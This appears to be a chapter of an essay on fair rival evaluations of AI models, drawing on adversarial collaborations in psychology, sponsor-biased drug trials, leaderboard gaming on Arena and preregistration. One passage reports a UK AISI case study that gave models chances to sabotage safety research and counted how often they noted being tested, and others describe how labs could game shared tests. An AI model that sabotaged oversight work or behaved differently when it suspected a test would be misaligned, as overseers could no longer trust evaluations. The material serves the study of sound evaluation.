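Hertwig and Kahneman jointly designed three experiments, and Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In the first, participants also estimated an unrelated filler item, the number of high-school teachers. Hertwig proposed the second experiment, which had no filler items. Kahneman proposed the third, which had five, and in which participants ranked the categories before estimating them. The table gives the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each category. The error appears when the estimate for a joint description is clearly higher than the estimate for bank tellers.

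| Description | First experiment, one filler | Hertwig's, no fillers | Kahneman's, five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joint description with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joint description with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With Hertwig's phrase, the error appeared in the first experiment, vanished in the one he proposed and returned in the one Kahneman proposed. If each man had run only his own follow-up, both could have published results that clearly supported their own side. Because they published all three experiments together, readers could see that the outcome depended on the filler items. None of the three authors had anticipated this pattern. Both opponents had also predicted that a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists", would remove the error, but it did not do so in the first experiment.

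The two men still interpreted the data differently. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out ambiguity as the explanation. Hertwig thought ambiguity still explained the second, and warned that researchers could make the error appear or disappear by choosing particular fillers. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override the mental shortcut he had proposed. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a later preregistered replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues with 1,032 participants, also had mixed results.

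### A clear result on a narrow question

*The effect of horizontal eye movements on free recall* (Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2015) reports a clearer result. Many earlier studies had reported that moving the eyes from side to side for 30 seconds helps people remember a list of words. Three sceptics who had failed to find the effect in two small pilot studies invited two researchers who believed in it to run a joint test. A sixth researcher served as referee.

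Before testing anyone, the two sides publicly registered an agreement on the design, the analysis, the grounds for excluding participants and the rule for stopping. Strongly right-handed students would study a list of words, then move their eyes sideways, move them up and down, or look at a fixed point, and then write down the words they remembered. The believers predicted that students would remember more words after sideways movement than after either alternative, while the sceptics predicted no difference.

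The adversaries measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | no improvement) / P(data | improvement)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more likely if the movements do not help than if they do, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. The collaborators agreed to test at least 20 people in each group, check the factor weekly, and stop when the factor comparing sideways movement with no movement reached either value. It passed 10 after five weeks, but they continued for one more week to strengthen the other comparisons and filed an amendment recording the change. The final sample was 73 people, and the factor was about 15 in favour of no improvement.

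The students who had moved their eyes sideways remembered 10.9 words on average, against 15.3 for those who had looked at a fixed point. The adversaries had agreed to test only whether the eye movements improved memory, so the planned analysis counted the lower score as evidence against an improvement but did not test whether the movements harmed memory. An analysis that both sides agree on can still miss outcomes worth knowing about.

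The adversaries also included a task with a well-established result. People recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "cat" after "dog", and the participants did so here. Without that check, the believers could have blamed the missing memory effect on a badly run laboratory. Lab A and Lab B could include a task on which both already know how their models behave, and look for a fault in the set-up if either model behaves differently.

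After the results, the two sides still disagreed about the older studies. The sceptics suggested that questionable research practices might partly explain the earlier successes. The believers responded with a statistical analysis, which they said showed that selective reporting alone could not explain the published results. The collaboration had answered the narrower question that both sides had agreed to test, which was whether the movements improved recall in a typical experiment. Rival labs could similarly test whether Model A leaks data less often than Model B on an agreed set of prompts, but the question of which model is safer is far too broad for one joint test.

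### A compromise that an outsider questioned

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration was about money and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off in data from people who had recorded their feelings during daily life. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being*, with Mellers again mediating.

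They concluded that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. It kept rising steadily for people in the middle of the happiness range and rose faster above $100,000 for the happiest people, so each side had been right about part of the population.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, called this account conciliatory but only thinly linked to the statistical evidence. The three authors took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier work rather than estimating it, then split the data there and compared the slopes on either side. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and Arslan pointed to such a jump among the unhappiest 15%, which does not fit the reconciled account.

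If Arslan is right, working with an opponent and a mediator did not stop the authors from settling on an answer that suited both sides. Lab A and Lab B could do the same by announcing that Model A is better at protecting data and Model B is better at refusing to help with fraud. That might be true, but it would also help both labs sell their models, and an outsider would need the scores and transcripts to check it.

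The paper also includes a note that Deaton took no part and that readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions. An agreement binds only the people who made it, and a company's safety researchers who sign a joint report may have no authority over the marketing department that quotes it.

### What participants thought of the experience

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark report what appears to be the only survey of people who have tried the method. They searched for published adversarial collaborations. To these they added two that were nearly finished and one whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately. They wrote to all 87 people involved in the 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Of these, 24 filled in a questionnaire and the other five gave interviews. Most had been adversaries,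 and three had been arbiters.

About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds. Others rejected the question because they thought science should be concerned with evidence, not with scientists' beliefs.

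No respondent said the results favoured the opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. If the opponents in a project had judged the results without bias, some of them should have said the other side did better. The respondents may have come mostly from winning sides, or they may have interpreted mixed results in their own favour, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

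The respondents were much more positive about the process. Most found it harder than their usual projects, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long, but the most common answer about conflict was that there had been none. A majority thought the resulting paper was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of those would want certain conditions, such as the right opponent. Of the other two, one said no and one had retired.

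These figures cover only people who finished. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, and the search could find few such projects because collaborations that collapse seldom produce a paper. The survey therefore cannot show how often the method fails, or whether failure leaves the two sides on worse terms. It also relied on participants' own accounts, with no separate measure of their beliefs or of the quality of their papers. Two of its three authors promote the method, since Clark leads the project at Pennsylvania and Philip Tetlock is her partner in it. They acknowledged most of these limits, but 27 out of 29 is still a poor guide to how two reluctant companies would get on.

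### What an arbiter does during a study

The three arbiters in the survey spent much of their time keeping the opponents working together. They paused meetings when tempers rose, and some negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads. They also pressed busy people to meet deadlines. These efforts may help explain why the adversaries remembered so little conflict.

An arbiter can also make decisions that would otherwise fall to people with a stake in the result. One of the three blinded herself to the experimental conditions before analysing the data and writing up the results. An arbiter between Lab A and Lab B could do the same by replacing the models' names with codes. Another team let a neutral co-author choose the analysis. In the income study, by contrast, Killingsworth did the analysis himself, even though he was one of the two people whose earlier findings were in dispute.

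Kahneman's earlier collaboration on regret had been with friends, but he said that his work with Hertwig needed an arbiter because both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. The work took a long time and was sometimes unpleasant. The two argued about exactly which predictions they had committed to, so the protocol makes the arbiter responsible for keeping records.

The arbiters in the survey also saw that each team, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident conclusions that contradicted the other's. A record of the proposals that each lab made and then dropped would let readers see this too, though neither lab may want to publish it.

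### Two companies with money at stake

The researchers in these projects had reputations to protect, but their universities did not lose customers when an experiment went badly. Several conditions that helped them are weaker between competing companies, and a few are stronger.

Isch and colleagues concluded that adversarial collaboration works best when there is a genuine, well-defined disagreement. Lab A and Lab B may disagree only about whose product people should buy. They can still make different predictions about a particular test, as they did over the new bank prompts. But a company may choose predictions that make it look good. Lab A could predict a modest score for Model A so that an ordinary result looks impressive, or predict an outcome it has already seen in private. An arbiter could ask both labs to declare any earlier runs on similar prompts, though it would have trouble checking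 their answers.

Both sides must also be willing to lose. When critics were casting doubt on priming, the effect of subtle cues on behaviour, Kahneman proposed that the psychologists who studied and believed in it form a chain, with each laboratory repeating a favourite result from the next. Almost nobody accepted. He concluded that they believed their findings were true but were not sure they could repeat them, and did not want to take the risk. A lab with doubts about its own model has the same reason to decline a reciprocal evaluation, and it could also lose sales. The labs that agree may therefore be the ones that expect to do well.

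Survey participants advised choosing an open and respectful opponent, and Blohm and colleagues found that teams needed goodwill to sustain the dialogue through many arguments. A developer has few comparable rivals and cannot pick the friendliest, but it can choose which employees to send. Isch and colleagues recommend including junior researchers, who are usually less committed to an existing theory. That would help if the obstacle were pride in a test suite, but less if it were money, since junior employees also depend on their lab's sales.

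Academics have a reason to finish even when the results disappoint them, because they get a publication either way. Some respondents had joined because they thought a joint paper would be easier to publish and more widely read. A company gains little from publishing a result that makes its product look bad. It may value a reputation for candour, as both companies apparently did in 2025, but that reward is less certain than a publication is for an academic.

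The arbiter would therefore need real power. A professor who abandons a joint study cannot easily stop the arbiter from publishing, but a company can withdraw access to its model or threaten to sue. Before the first trial, the labs would have to sign a contract giving the arbiter the transcripts and the right to publish them. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have stopped each from keeping the other's data, but a neutral custodian could have held the data for both. Tetlock told Berger that the ideal arrangement assumes a powerful central authority that can put great pressure on the parties to be reasonable. Clark's projects had no such authority, and she relied mostly on gentle persuasion. Whether a permanent body could hold that power over AI developers is a separate question from how to run a single study well.

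Companies are better placed than academics to put commitments in writing. Survey respondents described their agreements as "almost as a contract", but two companies can sign a real contract with penalties. They can also run experiments faster. Testing a few hundred students takes weeks, but a lab can put thousands of prompts to a model in a day, so the extra experiment that the protocol allows each side would take little time. Negotiation is the slow part. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition, took six or seven years to write a paper on when to trust it. A tested model can be out of date within months, as happened in 2025, so two labs would need to settle most of their terms once and reuse them.

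Clark thinks adversarial collaboration could work for almost any empirical debate. Tetlock is less sure, especially about disputes with high policy stakes, in which the participants are tied to political constituencies. He thinks they may apply different standards of proof to welcome and unwelcome claims, or reserve the right to change the standard when it suits them. He regards applying standards fairly as a moral commitment that no experiment can supply. Companies facing regulation also have constituencies, including investors and customers.

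An arbiter could at least require both labs to accept one standard before either sees a score, for example that more than five leaks in 1,000 trials counts as a failure. Lab A could not then call four leaks serious in Model B but negligible in Model A. The labs would still have to agree on the threshold, and both might prefer a lenient one.

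## Choosing tests, settings and access that favour neither lab

Lab A and Lab B have to agree on which tests to run and how to set up each model before they can agree on a threshold. Drug companies face similar decisions when they test a product against a competitor's, and the results usually favour the company that makes the decisions.

### Drug trials that the sponsor usually won

In 1996 researchers from Eli Lilly reported that the company's schizophrenia drug, olanzapine, had done better than Janssen's risperidone on some measures in a 28-week trial. According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Janssen criticised the methods in a press statement the next day and then announced its own trial. Two years later it presented the first results, which favoured risperidone.

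Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Two physicians read the abstracts for 30 of the sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug had come out ahead. They agreed every time, and the winner was the sponsor's drug in 27 cases. According to Bioethics Today, olanzapine won all five of the trials against risperidone sponsored by its maker, Lilly, while risperidone won three of the four sponsored by its own maker, Janssen.

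The reversals are possible because each drug can be better than the other at a certain dose, in certain patients or on a certain measure, and the sponsor chose all of these. A company might win often because it only pays for trials of drugs that really are better, but that doesn't explain the reversals, since two drugs can't each be better than the other overall.

Dose was the clearest example. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Janssen used 2 to 6 mg in one of its trials, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials that compared olanzapine with another drug often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose. The dose of some drugs also has to be raised gradually, so a short trial can end before they have taken full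 effect.

The choice of patients could matter as much. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients in those trials might already have tried it without success. The reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

Sponsors could also choose to measure an outcome that favoured their drug. Heres and colleagues questioned the value of measuring weight gain when the sponsor's drug is already known to cause little and the competitor's to cause a lot. In noninferiority trials, which aim to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival, some sponsors required their drug to achieve just over 60% of the rival's effect. Lab A could similarly call Model A "as safe as" Model B if its failure rate was no more than ten percentage points higher.

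Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof that these choices changed the results. They considered most of the biases subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. Their physicians rated abstracts, so selective wording may account for some of the 27 wins. The sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones in other respects, such as randomisation and data handling, but these strengths evidently do not make up for an unfair comparison.

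Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found a similar tendency across medicine. From a random half of the trials published in 2011, they took the 319 that compared treatments directly in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of these, which included 82% of the participants. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 57 industry-funded trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence, 55 (96%) succeeded. This success rate suggests that the trials were unlikely to produce results unfavourable to their sponsors, though the figures can't separate biased design from a sensible choice of which drugs to test.

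### Choosing after seeing the results

The drug companies made most of these choices before they had any data. A lab can also run many tests and then choose among the results. Suppose Model A and Model B are equally safe on all twelve candidate tests, so any difference between their failure rates is luck. Suppose also that each difference has a standard error of 3 percentage points, meaning it would typically vary around zero by about that much if the test were repeated. This would be the standard error if each model took each test 200 times and failed 10% of the time.

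Lab A runs all twelve tests and publishes the one on which Model A did best. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of twelve averages 1.63 standard errors:

average best lead = 1.63 × 3 ≈ 4.9 points

By the usual convention, a lead is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.9 points here. Luck alone gives Model A such a lead on any one test 2.5% of the time. Over twelve tests:

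chance of at least one significant win for Model A = 1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%

| Tests run | Average best lead for Model A | Chance of at least one significant win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 7% |
| 6 | 3.8 points | 14% |
| 12 | 4.9 points | 26% |

Lab B can search the same results for a win of its own. The chance that at least one lab finds a win is 46%.

Selecting which tests to publish still biases the result when a lab publishes six instead of one. If Lab A reports the six most favourable of the twelve differences, Model A leads by an average of 2.2 points. A reader who didn't know about the other six tests would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points for that average, so a lead due entirely to chance would typically come close to statistical significance.

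If readers know that Lab A ran twelve tests, they can require a larger lead. A threshold of about 8.6 points on any single test brings the overall chance of a false win for Model A back down to 2.5%. More trials also reduce the effect of luck. With nine times as many, the standard error falls to 1 point and the average best lead to 1.6. But extra trials don't correct the bias from a test that Lab A picked because Model A had practised on it, since Model A really is better at that test.

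### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies privately tested several unreleased variants of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested at least 27 variants before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 counting those on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The one variant Meta made public entered the ranking in second place, according to the paper's later conference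 version.

The researchers then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that any developer could test variants privately and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It also disputed a simulation by Singh and colleagues of how much private testing raised the best score. They had put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena said the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.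 Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed two effects. A company that tests several variants may find one that is truly better, which helps customers if the company releases it, or may just find the one with the luckiest score. The distinction is fair, and the experiment with identical copies isolates the second effect. It shows that luck can rank a model above four rivals, but it can't show how much Meta gained from luck.

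On Arena, new votes remove the luck from a score, but a reciprocal evaluation usually ends when the labs publish. Lab A and Lab B could make a similar correction by using one batch of prompts to choose among set-ups and a different batch to produce the published score.

In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. In its reply, it had proposed a similar label only for companies that tested more than ten models at once. But Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena does not let anyone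 stop a test of a publicly released model once the test has begun.

### Four ways to choose the tests

Suppose Lab A and Lab B have twelve candidate tests and want to run six. They could first discard any that cannot distinguish between the models. NAAIMES warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are useless for comparison.

**Nomination and veto.** Each lab nominates six tests, and the other vetoes three. This protects both labs from tests they consider rigged, but each will also want to veto the tests most likely to expose its model. Lab B has never run Lab A's test 6, but it could write a rough imitation, run it in private, and veto the real test if Model B leaks data on the imitation. Lab A could pad its list with plainly unfair tests so that Lab B wastes its vetoes on them. Unlimited vetoes would be worse, because only tests that both labs expected to pass would survive. Publishing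 each veto with its reason would make self-serving vetoes more embarrassing.

In a random draw, the labs pool their tests and pick six by lot. Neither can then choose which tests are picked, but each can still influence what goes into the pool. Lab A could split its jailbreak test into four near-copies and have four chances of drawing one. Even if neither lab does this and each submits six tests, a simple draw takes three from each only 43% of the time, and takes five or six from the same lab 8% of the time. The labs can avoid this imbalance by drawing three from each list. They also need a source of randomness that neither controls, such as the result of a public lottery named in advance. Otherwise, one of them could keep redrawing until it liked the result. A draw may also leave out something important. Test 9, on resisting being switched off, would have an even chance of being excluded.

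**Dividing and choosing.** Lab A divides the twelve tests into two sets of six, and Lab B chooses which set both models take. Suppose each lab supplied six tests, and Lab A expects its model to lead by 4 points on each of its own tests and trail by 4 on each of Lab B's. If Lab A puts all its own tests in one set, Lab B will choose the other, and Model A will trail on every test. If each set has three tests from each lab, the expected average difference is zero either way. Lab A therefore has a reason to make the sets equal, but equal sets can still favour one lab. If Lab A had supplied nine of the twelve tests, both sets could favour Model A. Lab B may also know things about Model B that Lab A could not allow for when dividing the tests. And if both labs wanted to be lenient, Lab A could put the most embarrassing tests in one set and Lab B could choose the other, without any explicit agreement.

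An outsider can write tests that neither model has practised on, since practice can raise scores a great deal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena examples in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. But most of the twelve candidate tests resemble ArenaHard more than the leaderboard, so practice could inflate scores on them too.

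The labs can still influence an outsider by choosing whom to hire, and an outsider who hopes for more work has a reason to please them. Evaluation can be a large business, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. New tests may also contain mistakes that have been fixed in older ones. The outsider would have to write fresh prompts for a second round, because a developer that runs its model through its own API receives every prompt the testers send.

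Vetoes and dividing mainly protect the labs from each other, and do little for the public if both labs want an easy exchange. A random draw is harder for the labs to manipulate together, provided someone else checks the pool. Only new tests remove the advantage of practice. Lab A and Lab B could combine these methods: draw two tests from each list, allow each lab one published veto, and ask an outsider to write two more tests on serious risks the draw missed. They would need to record this procedure before drawing any tests.

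### Identical settings and fair settings

After choosing the tests, the labs have to decide what counts as equal treatment. Identical settings can favour one model, because models differ in which instructions, tools and amounts of reasoning suit them. Similarly, comparing olanzapine with risperidone by giving every patient 12 mg would be unfair, because that is an ordinary dose of olanzapine but too much risperidone.

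NAAIMES separates scoring from the conditions under which a model produces its answers. Evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria, but whether they should use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. If Lab A wants to know how the models respond to a particular bank's instructions, it should give both models the same instructions. If it wants to know what each model can do, it should find the conditions that suit each one.

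Heres and colleagues suggested that a drug company ask its competitor to recommend a dose range and a schedule for increasing the dose of the competitor's drug, because the competitor knows its own drug best. For the same reason, Lab B's advice on setting up Model B is useful when Lab B wants a good score, as in a test of whether the model finishes its work honestly. In a test of dangerous skills, Lab B would prefer a low score and might recommend a weak set-up. Lab A should then do the tuning, and Lab B should be required to answer technical questions.

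Lab B could also game a test through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A prompt that made Model B refuse every question about bank accounts would stop it from leaking another customer's balance, but would also make it useless to the bank. The labs could accept only set-ups that they already recommend to customers, and include some legitimate requests to check that the model still does its job. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let developers choose a system prompt for public models, but the version in force by October no longer included that permission.

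Labs should not tune a model on the prompts used for its final score. NAAIMES recommends three separate sets, with a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. With 200 prompts from the bank, Lab A might use 5 to explore, 145 to tune and 50 to score. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and 50 prompts may be too few to detect a small difference. The labs should also give each model the same number of tuning attempts and record the set-ups they reject.

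### The version that customers get

Tests are of little use to customers if the tested model differs from the one on sale. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model listed shortly before release is identical to the one they will release, and removes it if it turns out to differ.

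Both labs could sign the same promise and name the exact version of each model. A lab could still recognise its rival's account and send the rival's requests to a more cautious version. To detect this, an arbiter could send a sample of the same prompts from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

Other settings need terms of their own.

| Setting | How it can favour one lab | What the labs could agree |
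|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | "High" effort may allow one model far more reasoning than the other | Test both at several levels and report the tokens and cost beside each score |
| Tools and harness | A harness modelled on one lab's product may suit that lab's model | Use a plain common harness, then each lab's public one |
| Safeguards | One lab may switch off more filters than the other | List the filters, then run the harmful requests with all of them on and again with all of them off |
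| Hosting | An outside host may run a compressed model or limit how much text it can read | Use each developer's own API |

Running two set-ups gives a lab another chance to pick the better result, so the labs must decide in advance which set-up will produce the main score.

### Access to a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write down plans or suspicions that do not appear in their final answers. A tester who can read this reasoning for only one of two models will find more to report about that model.

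The UK AI Security Institute had this problem, although it competed with neither company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The tasks gave the models opportunities to sabotage safety research, and the researchers found no sabotage. They also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning on and 26.5% with it off. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% and 12.7%, and GPT-5 never did.

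The researchers could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also wrote less while using tools. GPT-5 may have suspected nothing, or it may have noted its suspicions where the researchers could not see them. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to fully explain why GPT-5 had zero visible mentions of being tested, since the Claude models often mentioned tests even with reasoning off. But a model that can reason privately has less need to mention a suspicion in its visible text, so the lack of mentions does not show that GPT-5 was less suspicious.

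Other parts of the study also treated the models differently. Souly and colleagues built their harness by reverse-engineering Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used Sonnet 4.5 to play the users and simulate the tools. They based the safety research tasks on subjects that had already provoked unusual behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5. Those two models refused many of the tasks, while GPT-5 refused few. That may reflect a real difference, but the choice of tasks made refusals by Claude more likely. The researchers disclosed these choices and were not trying to rank the two companies. Lab A and Lab B would need stricter terms because they would be trying to produce such a ranking.

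The simplest rule would be for both labs to share their models' full reasoning or for neither to do so. Labs may refuse to share it because a competitor could use it to train its own model. In that case, an arbiter could read both models' reasoning and tell the labs only how many times it found each behaviour. If a lab rejects that too, the main comparison should use only both models' visible answers and tool use. A lab could still report what it found in one model's reasoning, but it should not score the other model better because its reasoning was unavailable.

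## What preregistration and registered reports changed in medicine and psychology

Lab A and Lab B can agree on fair tests and settings and still shade the results if either can change the analysis after seeing the scores. Suppose they give each model 100 new bank prompts, ten times each. Model A leaks a customer's data in 40 of its 1,000 trials, all from four prompts that cause a leak every time. Model B leaks in only 20 trials, each from a different prompt. Model A therefore leaks in twice as many trials as Model B (4% against 2%), but Model B leaks at least once on five times as many prompts (20% against 4%).

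Counting trials and counting prompts are both reasonable measures. If the labs had planned to count trials, Lab A could count prompts instead, and a reader who saw only the report would notice nothing wrong. Medical researchers use the term "outcome switching" for replacing the planned measure without saying so. Medicine has tried to prevent it by requiring researchers to register clinical trials, and psychology by encouraging preregistration and, since 2013, registered reports.

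### What each practice can block

Preregistration makes the switch visible. Lab A would have deposited a dated, uneditable plan naming the share of trials as the main measure, and anyone could compare that plan with the report. Pick, Takola and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that researchers can still run an analysis first and write the plan afterwards. But this takes deliberate misconduct, whereas people can switch outcomes while believing they have found a better measure.

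Reviewers assess a registered report twice. They read the plan before the researchers collect any data, and after the study they check whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. By then the journal has promised to publish, so the researchers gain less from a result that supports their hypothesis.

| Way of shading | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
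| Choosing an unfair test or setting | Puts the choice on record | Reviewers can object before the test runs |
| Changing the measure after seeing the data | Readers can find the change by comparing plan and paper | Reviewers compare them before publication |
| Dropping a study with unwelcome results | A public plan shows that somebody intended to do the study | The journal has already promised to publish |
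| Describing accurate results misleadingly | Has little effect | Reviewers check the interpretation |

The first row matters for the drug trials in which sponsors gave a competitor's drug at an unfavourable dose. A sponsor could have registered that dose in advance and followed the plan exactly. A reviewer who saw the plan before the trial began could have asked for a better dose.

### Heart trials before and after registration

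The most striking figures in favour of registration come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their trial before publishing it, while none of the earlier teams had.

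Registration required the later teams to name their primary outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of these teams' 25 trials had a significant positive effect on at least one other measure of heart disease. If the teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the change. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials as in the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparison treatments did not explain it. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, if anything. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin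 could rule out neither of these explanations, and they wrote that their study could not show that registration caused the change.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Every unregistered trial is old and every registered one is recent, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. "Registered" here means registered before publication, not necessarily before the trial began. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so some teams probably registered when their work was well under way.

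The 8% is also low for large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine, and 33 of them (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Fewer positive results in registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, made a similar comparison in psychology between the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

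The figure of 96% is implausible in itself. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target, and a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist, then:

share of positive results = 0.80 × (share of true hypotheses) + 0.05 × (share of false ones)

Earlier work in sports science found that more than 80% of papers supported their hypotheses. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 80% of studies would do so even if every hypothesis were true. By the same formula, 44% positive results would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is more plausible. Other evidence also suggests that ordinary papers contain too many positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018,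 and only about half of the papers replicated.

Registered reports could lower the share of positive results in two ways, by discouraging researchers from searching for an analysis that gives a significant result and by getting studies with negative results published. However, researchers choose whether to use the format. Those who doubt an effect, or who are replicating someone else's experiment, may find guaranteed publication especially attractive. If so, registered reports would contain more negative results even if the format did not change how anyone worked. Scheel and colleagues called reduced bias a plausible factor in the difference but did not claim that it explained all of it.

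Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, is an unusual comparison because most scientists think the effects do not exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026) write in *Study preregistration* that the field had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that those reports contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles. If there are no real effects to find, the difference more likely reflects less bias than less ambitious hypotheses.

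Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. Pick and colleagues found only one study that examined it separately from registered reports. In that study, the balance of positive and null results differed by one percentage point between preregistered psychology papers and others. Studies that reported larger benefits counted registered reports as preregistered papers, so the stricter format may have produced most of the improvement.

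Registered reports may also be better designed. For the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, half of them by the same lead authors and half on similar topics from the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind and rated the methods before seeing the results. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. Their lead was clear for the rigour of their methods and analysis, but slight and uncertain for novelty.

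The Center promotes registered reports, and its director of research was one of the study's lead authors. He acknowledged that the format was not randomly assigned, so careful researchers may choose it more often. Matching papers by the same lead authors reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an author may save the format for a favourite project.

A randomised trial would settle much of this, but the closest so far is a small experiment on a related policy, the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. When reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses, some randomly chosen authors can have a plan for the extra work accepted before they do it. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had reached a final decision. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review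 presented at a SIPS conference on improving psychological science, still found the evidence on registered reports in psychology limited.

### Switched outcomes in five medical journals

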